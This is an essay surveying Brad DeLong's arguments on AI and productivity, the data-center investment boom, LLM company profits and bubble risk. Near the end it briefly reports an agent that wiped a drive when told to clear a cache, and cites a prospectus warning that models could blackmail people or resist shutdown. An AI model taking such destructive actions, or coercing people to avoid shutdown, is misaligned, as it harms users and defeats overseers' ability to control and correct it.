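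DeLong argues that if these tools already made knowledge workers in general more productive, people like Orzel would have reorganized their work around them. Orzel's case is decent evidence against the idea that everyone benefits, but it can't show that few people benefit a lot. Small batches of high-stakes paperwork are also close to the worst case for AI by DeLong's own later test, which is whether the output is easy to check.

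In geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, by contrast, the economist Daniel Rock reports writing 10,000 lines of usable code in a day. But Rock and the newsletter's writer run a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, so his report is no better evidence than Orzel's spreadsheet. Thompson argued in 2026 that demand for AI no longer depends on most people learning to use it well, because a few people can direct many agents. On that view, the typical professional's experience matters less than DeLong thinks. DeLong replies that agents will mostly help managers whose work is already digital and easy to measure, though he warns that he offers "no warranty" for his beliefs.

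### The case for a larger effect

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, says AI has already begun to raise productivity. He helped develop the "J-curve", the idea that a new general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity, while firms spend time and money reorganizing, and raises it later. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the evidence he gave that February. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace, which implies that productivity rose. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade, and said the economy was entering a "harvest phase". He added that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

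Brynjolfsson also has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon, which he wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. That looked ambitious after growth of 1.1% a year in the 2010s, but he is ahead. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1% (Feng Difan, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). If that figure uses the bet's measure, growth of about 1.3% a year through 2029 would be enough for him to win.

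The bet doesn't settle the argument with DeLong, because it pays out on productivity growth from any source. Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and expects him to win, thinks the AI in today's statistics is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI, which produces text and images, is still too new to have much effect on them. If Rock is right, Brynjolfsson could win the bet even if DeLong has been right about LLMs so far.

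Baily and colleagues make a stronger argument for the long run. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth while it spreads, and the effect fades once everyone has it. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, makes research easier and so keeps leading to other inventions. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is one of these as well as a general-purpose technology. Scientists, for example, use Anthropic's Claude far more than their share of employment would predict. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this argument well, and if AI did the same for medicine or materials, Acemoglu's multiplication would leave out most of the benefit.

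They also list several reasons for caution, one of which is close to DeLong's own view of growth since 1870. Machine learning and other digital technologies have already contributed to recent growth, and their effect may be fading, so generative AI may have to replace that contribution before it can raise the growth rate.

In his 2026 article *AI and Our Economic Future*, summarized on Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, growth economist Charles Jones explains why even very capable AI might take a long time to speed up growth. A production process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. Software is about 2% of the US economy. Making it free and unlimited would help, but people would still need food, buildings and transport. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

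A standard formula gives the same result. If a share s of inputs becomes unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^k

where k is larger when the unlimited inputs can more easily replace the scarce ones. With s = 0.5 and k = 0.25, output rises by 19%. With the same k, automating 90% of inputs raises output by 78%, and automating 99% more than triples it. There is no ceiling as s approaches 1, so the remaining human tasks delay the acceleration without ruling it out. Some inputs, such as land, would stay scarce however good AI became. On this model DeLong could be right about the next decade and badly wrong about a later one.

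### The figures for 2026

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% during the quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but quarterly rates vary widely.

Investment in AI also raises GDP. Furman told Feng that AI still affects the US economy mainly by adding to demand, through the data-center boom. This growth is a very poor measure of what AI does for the people who use it. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so a $10 billion data center with $6 billion of imported chips adds $4 billion, even if the chips are never used. Any benefit from using the data center comes later, when its customers produce more or better things with the same work.

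Output per hour is a better test, but investment affects it too, because workers with more equipment usually produce more. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports estimates from the San Francisco Fed. Output per hour grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. That increase accounts for about 0.6 points of the one-point speedup, leaving roughly 0.4 for everything else, including AI.

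Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more skeptical. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since been reducing the surplus. Industries that had kept more workers slowed the growth of hours worked more sharply after 2022. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries did this or which had faster productivity growth. This is good evidence against a large effect from AI by 2024, when the detailed industry data end, but most firms had not yet tried AI agents by then.

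Newer figures from one industry give Brynjolfsson's view more support. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, grew 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That is about six points above the sector's average of 7.7% since 2010. But the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and even if it produced 6% of the country's output, those six points would add less than 0.4 points to national growth.

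Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, but they still think large and lasting effects are likely. Furman guesses that AI has added half a percentage point in total since 2019, or a little under 0.1 points a year, which is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. Even so, he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

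An effect of the size Acemoglu estimates would be almost impossible to see in figures that move by a full percentage point from year to year, so for now 2.1% is compatible with both DeLong's forecast and the early part of Brynjolfsson's J-curve. Slok, the Apollo chief economist whose optimism DeLong had set out to correct, has meanwhile become a skeptic. In October 2026 he wrote that there were "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

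The statistics may also be revised. Daly recalls that the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, but later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995.

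## Why he thinks companies are spending so much, and which dangers he takes seriously

If DeLong is right that AI will add little to GDP for years, the money going into data centers needs another explanation. In *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences*, from August 2025, he quotes Financial Times figures showing Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on course to spend more than $350 billion on data centers in 2025 and more than $400 billion in 2026. The big cloud companies took in only about $45 billion from generative AI in 2024.

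DeLong attributes the spending to fear. The people who run these companies got there by outmaneuvering slower rivals, and they remember how Nokia and BlackBerry lost out to the iPhone. Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results, but someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot has no reason to click on anything. An assistant that did people's shopping or kept them in touch with friends would threaten Amazon and Meta in the same way.

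DeLong bases his forecast on Netscape, whose web browser threatened in the 1990s to make Microsoft's Windows unimportant. Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows, and Netscape never became a platform. In his introduction to Noah Smith's *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* (2025), DeLong predicts that if OpenAI or anyone else gets close to that position, the big platforms will give away good-enough substitutes until the threat is gone.

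### What a monopolist would pay

The writer Dan Davies gives a small example of this logic, which DeLong republished in 2026 as *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*. A monopolist earns 100 a year. A new technology will cut that to 50 if the company does nothing, but only to 90 if it makes a big investment. The investment saves 40 a year, so the company should be willing to pay up to 40 a year for it. If it pays 30, it ends up with 60, which looks bad next to last year's 100 but is better than 50. If the threat is permanent and the interest rate is 10%, the company could pay up to 400 at the start, or four years of its original profits.

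None of this requires any new revenue. Davies likes Google's plan for an AI-driven search box but wouldn't pay for it, and Google would lose users at once if it charged. As a monopolist, Google already charges advertisers as much as they will pay. It could show more ads if people stayed on its pages longer, but they would then see fewer ads elsewhere. Total ad viewing would rise only if people spent time on Google that they used to spend on sites with no ads.

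The example also implies that defense explains a smaller share of the spending as the boom grows, because a company can't sensibly keep spending more each year than it stands to lose. DeLong cites Bloomberg's estimate of $650 billion for Big Tech's spending on AI computing in 2026.

Some of the platforms' behavior doesn't look defensive either. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026), DeLong reports that Google and Meta are renting chips to Anthropic that they had previously kept for training their own models. This brings them new revenue, but it seems inconsistent with trying to starve a rival. Meta also puzzles him for another reason. It used to give its models away, which he thinks was meant to stop others from earning enough to build a competing social network. Then, within two months, Mark Zuckerberg became one of the loudest believers in superintelligence. DeLong asked a Berkeley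 panel of AI critics to explain changes like this, and in his *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025) he says their answers missed the point.

DeLong sees motives besides defense. In *Yes: AI Is a Bubble* (2025), he half-jokingly divides the boom into eight ingredients, ranging from one part to eight parts. Five are reasons to invest: profit from real users (one part), religious hype (two), better ad targeting (three), crypto grifters looking for new victims (four) and the fears of near-monopolists (five). Fear is the largest of these five, but it makes up only a third of their total.

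### The forecast of December 2025

DeLong made his most specific forecast in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse* (2025). It contains four claims that events can test:

- Companies that sell their own LLMs will be "lousy businesses", because running costs are high and rivals soon catch up.
- Investors will notice, and the crash that follows will resemble the dot-com crash of 2000.
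- Cheap models, open-source code, better power grids and reusable chips will survive the crash and benefit people widely.
- The damage will stay limited as long as equity, rather than debt, pays for most of the boom.

He wrote that he could be wrong, but "I really do not see how I could be far wrong." He had sounded much less certain a month earlier in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (November 2025), where he counted about twelve forces at work and called himself "largely at sea". Half were familiar from earlier bubbles: grifters, wasteful overbuilding, infrastructure that ruins its investors but helps everyone else, firms all investing because the others are, a few solid businesses, and the risk of a financial crisis. The new ones included monopolists spending to defend their positions, quasi-religious enthusiasm, stronger ways of capturing attention, and changes in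 how people think together. Another was that a plain-language interface to data could be worth a great deal to users while turning its makers into commodity suppliers.

### Revenue first, profit maybe

The first claim has had the most thorough test. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays Financial Times figures that put Anthropic at $65 billion in July and OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August. The total mixes two measures because, as Evans (2026) points out, Anthropic counts revenue before paying the partners that run its models and OpenAI counts it afterwards. Even so, demand has been far stronger than skeptics expected. According to Understanding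 AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble*, Anthropic itself projected in late 2025 a little over $15 billion for all of 2026, and it took in $33 billion in the first nine months.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a $974 million profit in the second quarter, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Its operating loss over the nine months was nearly 4% of revenue, including a first-half loss of $693 million taken from the press reports in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic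 S-1*. OpenAI has reportedly put off its own stock-market listing until 2027, so it has no comparable prospectus.

A result near break-even is roughly what DeLong would predict. He compares LLM companies to airlines, which are extremely useful but compete so hard on price that almost all the benefit goes to passengers. But a company growing this fast may be choosing to spend its profits on growth, and one year of accounts isn't enough to distinguish that from a business that will never make much profit.

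DeLong's own confidence has fallen. In June 2026 he argued in *Inference Is Unlikely to Ever Be a Low Marginal Cost Operational Node* that Anthropic and OpenAI "ought to fail" if they went public, because running a model for one more customer will always cost real money, though he said he had no idea whether they would fail. In July he called the prospect of a seriously profitable Anthropic "a real shock". The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% within a year. As DeLong reconstructs the firm's case, new chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second at about 70% higher cost, which would make each token at least 90% cheaper. He replies that costs are falling for everyone, so competition will force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

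That reply depends on LLMs becoming a commodity. He said in August, in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, that he believed they would, but conceded that this was "an assumption, not something demonstrated". He also found a weakness in the argument of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, that models go out of date so quickly that companies must keep paying to train new ones. DeLong points out that if new models are that much better, customers may pay more for them or find many more uses for them, and if they aren't, companies can train fewer.

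Evidence on commoditization is mixed. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still grew by more than $5 billion. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, says open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, provide most of the performance of the leading models at a fraction of the cost. In July, SemiAnalysis still found them noticeably worse for serious knowledge work. The best of them remain some months behind. How much that matters depends on the job, since a company may accept a slightly worse meeting summary but not slightly worse code in its payment system.

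### If it crashes, who pays?

AI stocks did fall sharply in November 2026. In *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Krugman notes that the fall was much smaller than the dot-com bust, when the Nasdaq lost 70%, but about the same size as the first stage of that bust. Stocks fell after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, whereas DeLong expected the trigger to be investors realizing that nobody can charge for what Google gives away.

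Investors hadn't given up on LLM companies, either. Two weeks later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. This would not impress DeLong, who thinks the only realistic way for early investors to win is to sell to the public in time.

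His condition about debt was already in doubt when he made it. Shareholders in a failed company lose their money, but a borrower that can't repay may cause its lenders to fail too. In October 2025 DeLong had called the turn to debt and to suppliers financing their customers a bad sign. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan estimate that the big cloud companies' cash and high-grade bonds could probably cover the $700 billion that data centers would need in 2026, but not the more than $1.4 trillion needed in 2030. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects leases and other hidden debts to add about $3 trillion over ten years, according to Huxiu's summary of his October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

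These estimates suggest that debt's share is rising, though they don't give an exact figure, and hidden leases make one hard to calculate. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the commitment could be as hard to escape as a loan if demand fell.

The better comparison may be 1873, when bad railroad loans caused a banking crisis. Noah Smith points out that America had borrowed faster than the railroads could earn, not that it had built too many of them. The Sears catalog, which showed how much a national rail network could do for shops and customers, came fifteen years too late for the lenders. The tracks remained usable, and some of what the AI boom builds will last too, including software and power lines, but chips go out of date much faster than rails. One developer told the Financial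 Times that a site built only for training might be "a shed with obsolete GPUs" in ten years.

### Will businesses pay for agents?

Ben Thompson's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026), which DeLong quotes at length, agrees with him that most consumers don't want to pay for AI. Thompson thinks OpenAI was never likely to turn them into subscribers. But businesses have always paid for software that makes their employees more productive. Agents can also replace employees who are hard to manage, and they can increase sales as well as cut costs. Thompson adds that every big cloud company reports more demand for computing than it can supply, which is hard to explain if the spending is only defensive.

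Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and its 2026 revenue is the best evidence for Thompson so far. It also exposes a tension in DeLong's argument. Microsoft could give its browser away because an extra copy cost almost nothing, but if running a model is as expensive as DeLong says, no platform can afford to give unlimited agents to every company that wants them. The Netscape strategy should work much better against a chatbot that answers a few questions a day than against agents that write software around the clock.

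DeLong replies that agents are too unreliable. He quotes the engineer Paolo Perrone's arithmetic: an agent that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes a ten-step job only 20% of the time, because 0.85 to the tenth power is about 0.2. But the result is very sensitive to the success rate per step. At 99%, the agent finishes the job 90% of the time, and an agent that can check and repair its own work does better still.

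DeLong also warns readers that he was wrong about Uber. He had thought the company would very likely fail because it sold rides for less than they cost, but he says investors were willing to fund the losses for long enough and regulators looked away. Hubert Horan, who wrote *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026), objected in a comment that DeLong had drawn the wrong lesson. By Horan's account, Uber became profitable only after it gave up its low prices and used its market power against riders and drivers. If Horan is right, Uber's success is encouraging for LLM companies only if they can gain similar power over prices, which DeLong doubts.

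Besides Uber, he also underestimated Google and Facebook, and he admits that he doesn't understand why Amazon's cloud business is so profitable. He has repeatedly been too pessimistic about what technology companies could earn, even though in 2002 he was too optimistic about what computers would do for growth.

### Digital gods

DeLong thinks many people with no monopoly to protect have put so much money into AI because they have faith that someone will build a "digital god". In March 2026 he argued that talk of a digital god reassures investors that the gap between costs and returns is temporary, and encourages engineers and regulators to drop their usual skepticism. In *Yes: AI Is a Bubble* he tells readers to walk away from anyone who says a malevolent digital god will soon control their minds, and from anyone who claims to be about to build a benevolent one.

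He has also relayed a joke of Shalizi's that compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut AI development down before it kills everyone, to a man demanding steel cages for library card catalogs before they go feral.

The joke and much of DeLong's confidence about risk both depend on the idea that LLMs only interpolate. A belief can also be true even if it helps companies raise money. The main reply to him is that a system with a goal, some tools and enough skill can do harm without having a mind or understanding the goal. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes pursued a difficult aim for days without anyone having to settle whether they were thinking.

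In DeLong's June post, Perrone mentions an agent that took an instruction to "clear the cache" as an instruction to wipe the drive. DeLong uses this as evidence that agents make poor products, but it is also a small example of unintended harm. Anthropic goes much further in its 2026 prospectus, where it warns that its models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list every danger they can think of there to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, the warning fits badly with the idea that talk of superintelligence mainly serves to reassure investors.

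A wiped drive is far less serious than a catastrophe, and unreliable agents tend to fail at long, dangerous plans just as they do at useful ones. But that protection would disappear as agents improved. If Thompson is right that businesses can trust agents with long jobs, DeLong has less reason to dismiss the harm those agents could do by mistake or when people misuse them.

### Whose assistant is it?

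The danger DeLong does stress is that platforms will use AI to capture people's attention against their own interests. He calls this brain-hacking, meaning getting people to spend money or time in ways they later regret. This worry follows from his economics. If competition forces companies to give AI away, somebody still has to pay for the computers, most obviously advertisers. The free services that he expects to benefit users so much could therefore also lead them to waste a lot of money and time.

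DeLong hopes people will have their own AI tools, which he calls "information butlers", to filter what reaches them. In November 2025 he wrote that policy on competition, energy and data would help determine whether the outcome was broad growth or "another round of attention enclosure". He says less about who would build the butlers, or why a company that depends on advertising would give them access.

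DeLong offers little direct evidence that AI makes the problem worse, though he reports Meta's claim that its models have improved ad targeting. He relies instead on the history of Google and Facebook. He once believed that Google would ruin itself by filling search with junk written to attract clicks, and that Facebook would do the same by feeding people outrage, but both became enormously profitable.
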